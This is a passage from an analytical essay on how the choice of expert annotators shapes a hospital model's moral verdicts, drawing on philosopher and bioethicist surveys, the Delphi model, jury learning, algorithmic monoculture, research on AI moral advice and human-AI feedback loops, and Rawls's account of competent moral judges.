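The hospital chose its ten ethicists, and it could have chosen others. Suppose the candidates belong to two camps. Camp A gives little weight to remarks a patient made in passing, and camp B treats them as good evidence of what the patient wants. One patient has a poor prognosis and once told a neighbour that he would never want to live on a feeding tube. On files like his, a member of camp A answers "continue" with probability 0.9 and a member of camp B with probability 0.2.

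If 70 per cent of the pool comes from camp A, the average share answering "continue" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69, and the hospital continues treatment. If 30 per cent comes from camp A, the average is 0.41 and the hospital stops, though the facts about the patient are the same. In general, the average is 0.2 + 0.7 × (camp A's fraction of the pool), which exceeds 0.5 when camp A makes up more than about 43 per cent of the pool. In a pool of ten, the average is 0.48 with four members of camp A and 0.55 with five, so replacing one ethicist can reverse the instruction for every patient of this kind.

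Recruiting at random doesn't remove the problem. If the profession is split evenly between the camps, its overall share is 0.55, but a random pool of ten has four or fewer members of camp A 38 per cent of the time, and then the hospital stops. With a random pool of 100, the chance that its answer differs from the profession's falls to about 7 per cent. A larger pool only helps if the hospital recruits from the whole profession. If it recruits from a university where camp A makes up 30 per cent of the staff, a larger pool just brings the share closer to 0.41.

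Testing the model on held-back files would not expose any of this, because their labels come from the same ten people.

### What professional philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey sent in late 2020 to 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of those, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Among those who answered the question on moral theory, about a third accepted or leaned toward each of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, and some chose more than one. Only 25 per cent chose virtue ethics alone, 20 per cent deontology alone and 21 per cent consequentialism alone, so a panel whose members all held any one of these theories would leave out most of the profession.

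The divisions vary a great deal from one moral question to another. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Rows in the table may not add up to 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

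| Question | Most common answer | Opposing answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | yes, 63% | no, 13% | 23% |
| Push the man off the footbridge? | no, 56% | yes, 22% | 22% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | yes, 82% | no, 13% | 5% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | no, 75% | yes, 18% | 7% |
| Is genetic engineering of humans permissible? | yes, 64% | no, 20% | 16% |
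| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | yes, 48% | no, 45% | 10% |

A hospital would have to recruit very selectively to find ten philosophers who mostly favour capital punishment, but without selecting for their views it could get a majority either for or against eating meat. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which 60 per cent of ethicists rated eating meat negatively, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. A model trained on labels from a whole philosophy department could therefore give the opposite answer to a model trained on labels from only the department's ethicists.

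Bourget and Chalmers also measured how philosophers' answers correlate with their specialisms. The strongest correlation on a practical moral question is −0.42, between specialising in the philosophy of religion and thinking abortion permissible. Only about 8 per cent of respondents have that specialism, so the difference in opinion is larger than the correlation might suggest. If the answers are treated as yes or no and "other" is left out, the correlation implies that around 37 per cent of philosophers of religion think abortion permissible, against 90 per cent of other respondents. This conversion is rough, since respondents could also say they leaned one way. On those figures, most of a pool of experts would think abortion impermissible once philosophers of religion made up more than about three quarters of it.

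Other specialisms matter less. Philosophers of law lean slightly toward deontology (a correlation of 0.13), specialists in ancient philosophy toward virtue ethics (0.15) and general philosophers of science toward consequentialism (0.14). No practical moral question appears among the strongest correlations for specialists in normative ethics and applied ethics, the people a hospital would most likely call. An ethicist's views on moral theory seem to predict her practical judgments better than her being an ethicist does. Accepting consequentialism, for instance, correlates at 0.42 with willingness to push the man off the footbridge.

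The result also depends on the experts' ages. Younger philosophers are more likely to accept veganism, with a correlation of 0.27 between year of birth and acceptance. A pool of new lecturers would therefore tend to differ from a pool of professors near retirement, and the same department might reach a different verdict in 2040.

More than half of the survey's respondents worked in the United States, 80 per cent placed themselves in the analytic tradition, and about a fifth of those who gave their gender were women. Women and specialists in ethics and political philosophy made up a smaller share of respondents than of the philosophers invited.

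### Bioethicists, doctors and the public

A hospital would be more likely to recruit bioethicists than philosophers in general. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States, 48 per cent of the 1,713 contacted, on topics including abortion, medical aid in dying and the allocation of scarce resources. Bioethicists' commitments in moral theory predicted their views on these issues, as they do among philosophers. Two bioethicists with the same job and the same training in hospital procedure can therefore still differ in moral theory and in their views on these issues.

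Bioethicists also differ from the people their advice affects. They are more likely than the American public to think abortion permissible and less likely to approve of paying organ donors. The commentary *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (2024) points out that their views differ from clinicians' too. A hospital's model could therefore give different answers on such topics depending on whether its labels came from the ethics committee, doctors or patients.

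Bioethicists may differ from the public because they have thought longer about organ markets, or because people with certain views choose to become bioethicists. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, so the gap is not evidence that either side is wrong. According to a summary of the survey by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, bioethics is less diverse than the American population and even than other academic disciplines. Leah Pierson, the lead author, told Kusterbeck, a trade journalist, that a homogeneous field lacks some of the experience needed for complex ethical questions, and that this undermines its legitimacy. Missing experience could make the field's verdicts worse, but a lack of legitimacy would be a problem even if every verdict were right.

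Experience and selection are just as hard to separate among doctors. Lee, Price and colleagues (2009), in *Survey of doctors' opinions of the legalisation of physician assisted suicide*, sent questionnaires to 1,000 senior doctors in England and Wales and analysed 372 replies. The general public widely supports assisted dying, but 39 per cent of the doctors favoured changing the law to allow assisted suicide, 49 per cent opposed it and 12 per cent took neither position. Doctors who cared for dying patients were less likely to support the change, and religious belief was also associated with doctors' views.

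Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict expert judgment on assisted dying, and it has palliative care doctors label the training cases because they know the most about death. The model's predictions will be more negative than if the hospital had recruited doctors at random. These doctors may have learned how often a wish to die passes once someone treats the pain, in which case their experience has improved the labels. Or people who already oppose assisted dying may be more likely to go into palliative care, in which case the hospital has only selected doctors from one side of the debate. The labels would look the same either way, so the hospital can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

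### Delphi, a model of crowdworkers' verdicts

The surveys show that different pools hold different views, but not how those differences affect a model's verdicts. The most closely studied example is Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Delphi classed "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong.

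The team built Delphi by training an existing language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. They compiled the collection from datasets that other projects had gathered from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They also generated extra examples from existing verdicts, so the collection contains more judgments than people gave. For instance, if an annotator had written that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, the team could add the statement that it is rude to do so, with the label "no". On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. It reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the data, so a fairly small batch of labels was enough for it to reproduce most of the crowdworkers' judgments on simple cases.

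These annotators were not moral experts, because Jiang and colleagues chose to learn from people at large instead of from moral authorities. Based on what the original datasets reported, they describe the annotators as mainly educated, white and American.

#### Putting Delphi through personality tests for morals

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked what general principles Delphi had learned from these separate verdicts. They rewrote three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook so that they suited a program that could only answer "good", "bad" or something neutral. Delphi was sensitive to wording, so they wrote several versions of most statements and added up the answers. In one part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement, so to find any differences they had to test how consistently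 it rejected mild opposites, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history."

| Questionnaire | Delphi's results | People with similar results |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale (44 statements) | individual rights mattered most, then religious and purity-based reasons, then duties to the community | Americans, especially younger ones, in relying mainly on individual rights |
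| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 statements) | care and fairness scored highest, authority and purity lower, loyalty lowest | liberals and highly educated people |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (9 statements) | complete agreement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and no agreement that harming someone is acceptable for a greater good | Democrats, who accept the first idea more often than Republicans and the second less often |

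Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's outlook tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who probably supplied most of its labels. This is uncertain because some of the datasets came with little information about their annotators, and none included their politics. They inferred the liberal leaning from studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where the annotators worked.

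Some results went against the pattern. People whose morality centres on individual rights tend not to condemn harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned all five such acts it was given. It also called 11 out of 16 breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which people had rated as odd but not immoral. Although it otherwise rejected harming someone for a greater good, it approved of diverting the trolley.

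The match between Delphi and its annotators is suggestive but doesn't prove that the annotators caused it. Fraser and colleagues tested one model and compared it with the average views of broad groups. Delphi was built on a language model trained on internet text, which could have shaped some of its judgments. A stronger test would have two pools of annotators label the same situations, then train two copies of the same model, one on each pool's labels. Any consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the labels.

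Delphi's answer on abortion also changed between versions. According to press reports cited by Fraser and colleagues, an early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder". Version 1.0.4, released after the developers had altered the system, answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. Because Delphi gave a single verdict per question, neither answer could have represented both groups.

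#### The critics and the reply

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), written soon after Delphi went online, questioned the Delphi team's claim that its data were diverse. The paper distinguished diversity of moral views, annotators and situations. A collection can contain situations ranging from toilet cleaning to nuclear war and still have labels from people with much the same background. The annotators whose background was known were mostly white and North American, and the Delphi team had no evidence that the annotators held a wide range of moral views.

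In the published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues extend the argument to any model of this type. They argue that even a perfectly trained model can only imitate how the people who labelled its data judged at the time. Averaging the judgments of more people does not solve this. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come close because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral questions have no such check. The critics cite prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on labels from those places could reproduce it.

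They also object to calling such a model purely descriptive. A report that 70 per cent of Americans disapprove of something describes Americans, but a user who gets the answer "it's wrong" from a program is being told how to regard the action, whatever the program's makers intended. Diverse views then become a problem for the makers. Conflicting verdicts are useful in a description of what people think, but a program that gives one answer per question has to drop some of them or contradict itself.

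In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that Delphi represents a limited slice of the population, that releasing the judgments does not mean endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also measured some of its faults, using sentences that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted these sentences in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. When the sentences said that people *should have* the right, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the contradictions may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than what they are owed.

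One defence of the general approach is that learning from many people's verdicts leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing rules would. This is true up to a point, but researchers still decide whom to ask and what to ask them. To reduce Delphi's bias, the team behind it selected 78,131 questions that the public had put to it, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid annotators to correct the answers. Retraining with these corrections cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. For that test, the team assumed that every group has every right. This is a good standard, but adopting it was the researchers' own moral choice and did not come from the crowd's verdicts.

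Jiang and colleagues' other defence is that people's moral systems have a lot in common. They cite work in law, anthropology and psychology, and hope that a model could learn the points on which nearly everyone agrees. If such points exist, the choice of annotators would matter little for them. But the critics' strongest examples are questions on which a majority and a minority disagree. Jiang and colleagues also propose using general moral principles to correct the crowd's judgments, and built a trial version with ten rules based on Bernard Gert's work. They note that other sets of rules would work too, so someone would have to choose the rules as well as the annotators.

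#### What carries over to experts

Delphi provides little evidence about which values a model of ethicists would have. It was trained on the judgments of crowdworkers, who tend to be young and have lower incomes, and who answered questions about phone calls and wedding clothes. A hospital's ethicists would be older, have more training, and read whole files. Their disagreements might also follow different patterns, since bioethicists' moral theories predict their views on the cases.

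The influence of the pool's makeup does carry over from Delphi to the hospital's model, because both learned to match their labels. Expertise can improve the labels, but the model still depends on who supplied them. Adding more labels doesn't remove that dependence either. Delphi had over a million examples, and its developers still describe it as representing a narrow group.

### Letting the user choose the jury

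If the makeup of the pool of experts affects the answer, a system could let its user set it openly. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes such a system for deciding whether online comments are toxic. Its model predicts how each annotator would label a comment, instead of predicting the average. The user specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members are women, and the system fills it with simulated annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted verdicts. When people who might use such a tool in their work designed their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

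Those annotators were not ethicists, and judging rude comments is different from deciding about life support. Still, the choice of jury changed the label on about one in seven comments. If the hospital's model worked this way, a doctor could see that a patient's score is 0.69 with one mix of ethicists and 0.41 with another. She would then know that the verdict depends on a dispute among ethicists, which she could not see from a single score of 0.55.

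The method has two limits. First, it can only reweight people who are in the data. If the hospital had recruited nine ethicists from camp A and one from camp B, it could give the one from camp B half of the weight, but half of every label would then depend on one person's quirks and moods. Second, someone still has to choose the right mix. It is defensible to match the jury to the general population, the patients in the ward or the profession, and each jury could give a different verdict. The hospital could also be tempted to try several juries and keep the one whose answers it liked.

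### When the makeup of the pool matters little

In the two-camp formula, changing the mix of experts moves the average by the change in camp A's share multiplied by the gap between the camps. The mix can reverse a verdict only if the camps fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If camp A answers "continue" with probability 0.95 and camp B with 0.85, the average is between 0.85 and 0.95 for any mix, so the hospital always continues.

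Even then, choosing people by some other characteristic has little effect if that characteristic is only weakly related to their camp. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, being a woman correlates at −0.13 with diverting the trolley. By the same rough conversion as before, about 73 per cent of women and 85 per cent of men who chose a side would divert it. Raising the share of women from a fifth to a half would lower the overall figure from about 83 to 79 per cent, and even an all-female pool would vote to divert.

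In a larger test of this kind, Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers so that gender and broad area of specialisation matched those of all the philosophers they had invited. Few results moved by more than 3 percentage points, and only two, on the nature of beliefs and whether a contradiction can be true, moved by more than 5. The share who thought first-trimester abortion permissible went from 79.0 to 77.7 per cent (these figures count people who skipped the question, so they are lower than the one in the table). This is good evidence that moderate changes in who answers often matter little. It is weaker evidence about extreme changes, such as recruiting only from a religious college, or about groups whose disagreements don't follow gender or specialism.

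In 2021 the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that the public's intuitions about philosophical cases are also surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery disputed this in a 2023 reply, arguing that demographic differences do exist. Jiang and colleagues cite both sides. For the hospital, the size of a difference matters more than its existence, because if two groups differ but would both vote to continue, the result for the patient is the same.

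Edmond Awad and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to trolley cases in 42 countries. In every country, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push a man in front of it, but how willing they were varied considerably. A model that only had to rank the two actions could therefore be trained on responses from any of these countries, but if it had to predict "yes" or "no" for one action, the result would depend more on which country its labels came from, especially if opinion was close to evenly split.

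On these two cases, Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers matched those of most philosophers who had a definite view in 2020, in favor of diverting the trolley and against pushing the man. Although crowdworkers and philosophy professors are very different groups, the choice between them seems to have mattered little here. There is no reason to expect the same on eating meat, where ethicists and other philosophers already differ.

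To check whether its choice of ethicists affects a verdict, a hospital can ask its ten ethicists in advance about general questions, such as how much a casual remark should count, and use the answers to sort them into two camps. It can then average each camp's verdicts separately on all 400 files. If both averages for a file fall on the same side of 0.5, no mix of the two camps would change the verdict; otherwise, the verdict depends on how many ethicists the hospital hired from each camp. The check compares only the camps that are present, so it would miss a bias that all ten ethicists share.

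## What happens when one panel's view is applied widely

If all ten ethicists share a mistake, it affects only one hospital's patients until other hospitals start using that hospital's model. But good judges are scarce, and some people try to spread a trusted judge's view as widely as they can.

### Predicting a trusted judge

Ozzie Gooen, who designs forecasting software, proposed a method called prediction-augmented evaluation, for use when a trusted judge or panel doesn't have time to evaluate every case. Forecasters predict what the judge would conclude about each case, the judge evaluates a random sample, and the organisers score the forecasters on that sample. Since forecasters don't know which cases the judge will evaluate, they have a reason to predict all of them carefully.

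Suppose the ten ethicists have 400 hours for 100 difficult files. They could spend four hours on each file, or draw ten at random and spend 40 hours on each. If forecasters predict the outcome for all 100, the hospital gets an estimate of a 40-hour judgment for every file. Engineers could later train a program to make the predictions. Gooen listed moral questions among the possible uses, and expected the hard part to be getting people to agree on how the judge should evaluate them.

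A 2019 experiment, reported in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, tried the method on historical claims. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely each was to be true. One claim was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than continental Europe's had. Forecasters predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research. She then drew eight claims at random and spent six hours on them.

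One group of 19 forecasters came mainly from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The other group were online crowdworkers. The first group's average forecast scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70 per cent chance to something that then happens. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates both scored about −4, comparable to giving it a 5 per cent chance. The crowdworkers were at a disadvantage because they put in less effort and didn't know whose judgment they were predicting.

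Asking the 19 forecasters cost 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly and yielded about 72 per cent as much information per unit of money. The method could become cheaper than asking her only if a less expensive crowd or a program replaced the forecasters. Even so, the experiment showed that a group could predict much of what one careful person's research would find.

The experiment did not test whether Van Nostrand was right. To calculate the value of the forecasts, the experimenters assumed that she was unbiased and treated the average of her final estimate as the truth. Suppose she overrated every claim that flattered Britain by 15 percentage points. A forecaster who knew this and added 15 points would have scored better than one who got the history right. A reader of the companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, similarly commented that forecasters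 who think the judge is biased earn nothing by telling her.

The experimenters suggest asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions. Someone who can predict Van Nostrand accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. The experimenters also acknowledge that the predictions may have been partly self-fulfilling. Before judging, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and models, with the conclusions removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were trying to predict.

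### One model for 100 hospitals

Suppose that 100 hospitals each have their own ethics committee, and that each committee has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about a given type of case, independently of the others. One type might be unconscious patients who left no instructions but once made a casual remark about life support. The hospitals then replace their committees with one model, which is wrong about 20 per cent of types.

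| | 100 separate committees | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wrong decisions | 30% | 20% |
| Hospitals that are wrong about one type of case | about 30 | none or all 100 |
| Chance that three hospitals in a row are wrong about the same patient | 2.7% | 20% |

The average patient is better off with the model. But a family that distrusts the first hospital's answer used to have a second chance elsewhere, and now the other hospitals will repeat the first one's mistake. Mistakes also become harder to notice. A doctor who moves between hospitals may ask why 70 of them continue treatment and 30 stop, but there is no such difference to ask about when all 100 stop.

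The table flatters the committees by treating their errors as independent. Where they already share a mistake, a shared model changes little.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call the general problem outcome homogenization, where the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they meet. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. The ratio is 0.027/0.027, or 1, for three of the separate committees and 0.2/0.2³, or 25, for three hospitals that share the model.

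Decision-makers can have this problem without using the same model. Bommasani and colleagues used credit and census records to train sets of models for different predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets on the same people's records and others on separate samples. In the comparison they report most fully, the error rates were almost identical, but the models with shared data more often failed the same individuals. This pattern held generally, but not in every test. Hospitals that bought different software trained on the same ten ethicists' labels might therefore fail many of the same patients, and checking accuracy at each hospital separately would not reveal it.

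The evidence on sharing a large pre-trained model is less clear. In Bommasani and colleagues' image tests, models adapted from one pre-trained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. How engineers adapted the shared model also affected the results.

Hospitals might try to restore independence by consulting several chatbots. If the errors of any two of *n* advisers have a correlation of *r*, the advisers' average is about as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, so ten copies are about as reliable as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and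 Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. At 0.78, three models are about as reliable as 1.2 independent ones. These questions were about events, and errors on moral questions could be more or less correlated.

#### When a better model makes decisions worse

In the table, the shared model reduces the average number of mistakes, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this advantage can disappear. In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same candidates, and each hires one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

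This happens because, when both firms use the same list, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on it, and the list's errors affect both choices. A separate ranking, even a slightly worse one, adds new information about the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better to re-rank the remaining candidates than to hire the second name on its first list.

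The proof does not apply directly to the 100 hospitals, because it depends on firms competing for the same people. A decision to continue one patient's treatment doesn't usually remove an option for the next patient. Even in hiring, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. For the hospitals, the stronger objection to a shared model is that the same patients lose out at every hospital.

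### Whether people follow a machine's moral advice

A shared model would do less to make hospitals alike if doctors treated its score as one opinion among several. People often say they don't want moral advice from a machine. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this reluctance in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Participants who saw only the dilemmas chose AI over a human expert 27 per cent of the time. Others read both Appiah's answer and one that GPT-4 had written in his style. They found GPT-4's more useful 47 per cent of the time when they knew who had written each answer, and 54 per cent when they didn't.

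Part of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may have come from a change in the question. People were asked whom they would like to consult in one case and which answer was more useful in the other. In a pilot, a small panel of academics and clergy who didn't know the source of each answer chose the AI's 55.5 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to show a real preference. Meincke and colleagues also describe a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above The Ethicist's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness.

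In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by university students. Such ratings show that people find the advice convincing, but not that it is right. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to writing style. A hospital's model could gain influence in the same way if a chatbot wrote fluent explanations for its scores.

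Approving of advice is also different from acting on it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. They showed people one of these answers before asking them about the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, 63 per cent approved of pushing the man after reading advice in favour, compared with 25 per cent after reading advice against, although they knew the advice came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have given the same judgment without advice.

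In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers tested whether ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people by removing them and leaving only the recommendation. Approval of pushing the man was 77 per cent after advice in favour and 23 per cent after advice against, compared with 70 and 27 per cent when the arguments were included. The differences between the two versions could be due to chance. Advice that the researchers attributed to a "moral advisor" also had a similar effect with or without arguments. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it. If so, a 0.8 with no explanation could sway a doctor as much as a reasoned report would.

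None of these participants was a doctor treating a patient, and people sometimes resist machine advice. In two studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's but less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. *A moral Turing test* reports that people agree more with moral justifications they believe a human wrote, regardless of who wrote them. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that users can reject advice, ignore it or look for a second opinion, but warn that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them.

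The second opinion matters most for the 100 hospitals. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, found that robots swayed people's moral choices as effectively as human advisers did, but that people often moved back toward their original view after hearing different advice. A doctor in a hospital with its own committee might hear such advice from a colleague at another hospital. But if every hospital uses the same model, the colleague has probably seen the same score and is less likely to offer a different view.

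The influence can also outlast the decision. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one instructed to reason from duties and the other from overall well-being. Each group's judgments shifted toward its chatbot's principles. When people answered the dilemmas alone two weeks later, most of the shift toward well-being and a smaller part of the shift toward duties remained. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that grew stronger over two weeks. A model can therefore change the judgments that its developers will later want to collect.

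### When the experts learn from the model

Models go out of date, so the hospital will need new labels from time to time. If its ethicists have been using the model, their new verdicts will partly reflect the model's output.

Suppose the model scores a certain kind of file at 0.65, the ethicists' average, and every year each ethicist moves 30 per cent of the way from her own score toward the model's. Their average stays at 0.65, so any bias they share is unchanged. But the spread of their personal leanings falls from 0.20 to 0.14 after a year and about 0.10 after two. The ethicists would only be converging on an average of their own earlier views, but the hospital might see the convergence in a noise audit and take it as a sign that they were finding the answer.

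If the model reports only the majority's answer, the average itself moves. Suppose 60 per cent of the ethicists' verdicts are "continue" and the model always outputs "continue". If 30 per cent of the remaining "stop" verdicts change each year and none change back, the share of "continue" verdicts rises to 72 per cent after one year, 80 after two and 86 after three, without any new argument or fact about the patients.

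*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a loop of this kind produced in the laboratory. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people called 53 per cent of all the sets sad. An image-recognition program trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad. New participants then judged each set, saw the program's answer, and could change their own. Before this stage they had called about 50 per cent of the sets sad, and by the last block of trials they called 61 per cent sad.

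The program exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When it was trained on accurate labels, with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias was only 3 points. When it was trained on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it classified every set as sad, because always giving the more common answer was the best it could do. The risk for the hospital is therefore greatest on the files where its ethicists are least consistent.

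When Glickman and Sharot replaced the program with other people, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of their disagreements with the program but only 11 per cent of their disagreements with other people, partly because the program's answers were more biased and partly because it was labelled an AI. In another task, participants judged which way dots were moving. They said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

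Having the ethicists record their verdicts before they see the model's score may not be enough to prevent bias. The rise to 61 per cent was in the answers people gave before they saw the program's answer to that set, so they had carried the bias over from earlier sets. The hospital would also need labels from ethicists who had not been using the model, and they will be hard to find if every hospital uses it.

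The hospital could measure how far its ethicists' answers had drifted from their original ones, but it couldn't tell whether the drift was an error. The ethicists might have learned something from the model. In the dots task, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, so a model with good moral judgment could plausibly improve the judgment of its users.

### The case for sharing one model

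Many patients have no panel of ethicists to consult. A small rural hospital may have no ethics service, and a doctor on a night shift can't wait for a committee to meet. Meincke and colleagues similarly point out that newspaper columns can give only a few people personal advice. For these patients, the alternative to a shared model is often one tired doctor's judgment, and even a model with a known bias could improve on that.

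Using a single panel also has the advantage of treating patients equally. With separate committees, about 30 hospitals treat a given type of patient differently from the other 70, and patients can't choose which ambulance comes. That variation protects some people from a widespread mistake only by exposing others to a local one. It is hard to defend to a patient who received the wrong treatment because of the county she lived in.

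A single model is also easier for critics to check and correct than many separate committees. A disability organisation that suspects committees of undervaluing disabled patients' lives would have to examine 100 of them, many of which meet in private and keep few records. With a shared model, it could submit pairs of files that differ only in the disability, publish the results and demand a correction that would reach every hospital. This works only if outsiders can test the model, see who supplied its labels, and make somebody answer their complaint. If a company keeps all of this secret, patients have no means to challenge the judgments that the model applies everywhere.

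Access to the labels also lets people see whose view the hospitals have adopted. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx as approximating the advice of the particular ethicist who trained it. A hospital may reasonably choose an ethicist to advise its own staff. Applying her view to patients in 100 hospitals, most of which had no part in choosing her, requires more justification, even if she is usually right.

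The hospitals could keep some of the committees' independence with modest effort by using Gooen's random sampling. For each type of case, 50 hospitals chosen at random would each send one patient's file to a committee that has never used the model. With the error rates assumed above, about 15 of the 50 committees would disagree with the model if it was right and about 35 if it was wrong, a difference large enough to prompt a review. But the check would miss any mistake the committees share with the model.

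## Whether agreement among experts is evidence of moral truth

If 35 of 50 outside committees agree with a hospital's model, the hospital will probably take that as a sign that the model is right. This assumes that qualified people who agree about a moral question tend to be right about it. Patients assume the same of doctors who agree on a diagnosis, but a scan or an autopsy can later show whether the doctors were right. In ethics the assumption needs a defence, and the philosopher John Rawls worked one out.

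### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for a reasonable method of deciding whose interests should come first when interests conflict. He thought the objectivity of ethics depends on whether such a method exists, not on whether emotions cause moral judgments or whether moral codes differ around the world. He considered science objective because it has reliable ways of testing its claims, and he thought ethics could be objective in the same way.

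His method begins with people he calls competent moral judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know how the world works and the facts of the case. They must be reasonable, meaning they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to change their minds and try to allow for their own prejudices. They must also understand the conflicting interests sympathetically and weigh each one as carefully as if it were their own. An ethicist who has never been seriously ill, for example, would have to imagine what a feeding tube means to a man who dreads one.

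Rawls leaves a person's conclusions and principles out of his definition of a competent judge because he wants to support a principle by showing that competent judges decide cases as it requires. This argument would be circular if people counted as competent because they accepted the principle.

Only some of these people's verdicts count as what Rawls calls considered judgments. The hospital's labels would meet only some of his requirements.

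| Rawls's requirement | The ten ethicists' verdicts |
|---|---|
| The judge faces no penalty for the verdict and gains nothing from it | Probably pass, unless the ethicists hope for more work from the hospital |
| The conflict is real, fairly ordinary and not especially difficult | The patients are real, but many of the files are difficult |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a say | Fail, because the ethicists read a summary and never meet the family |
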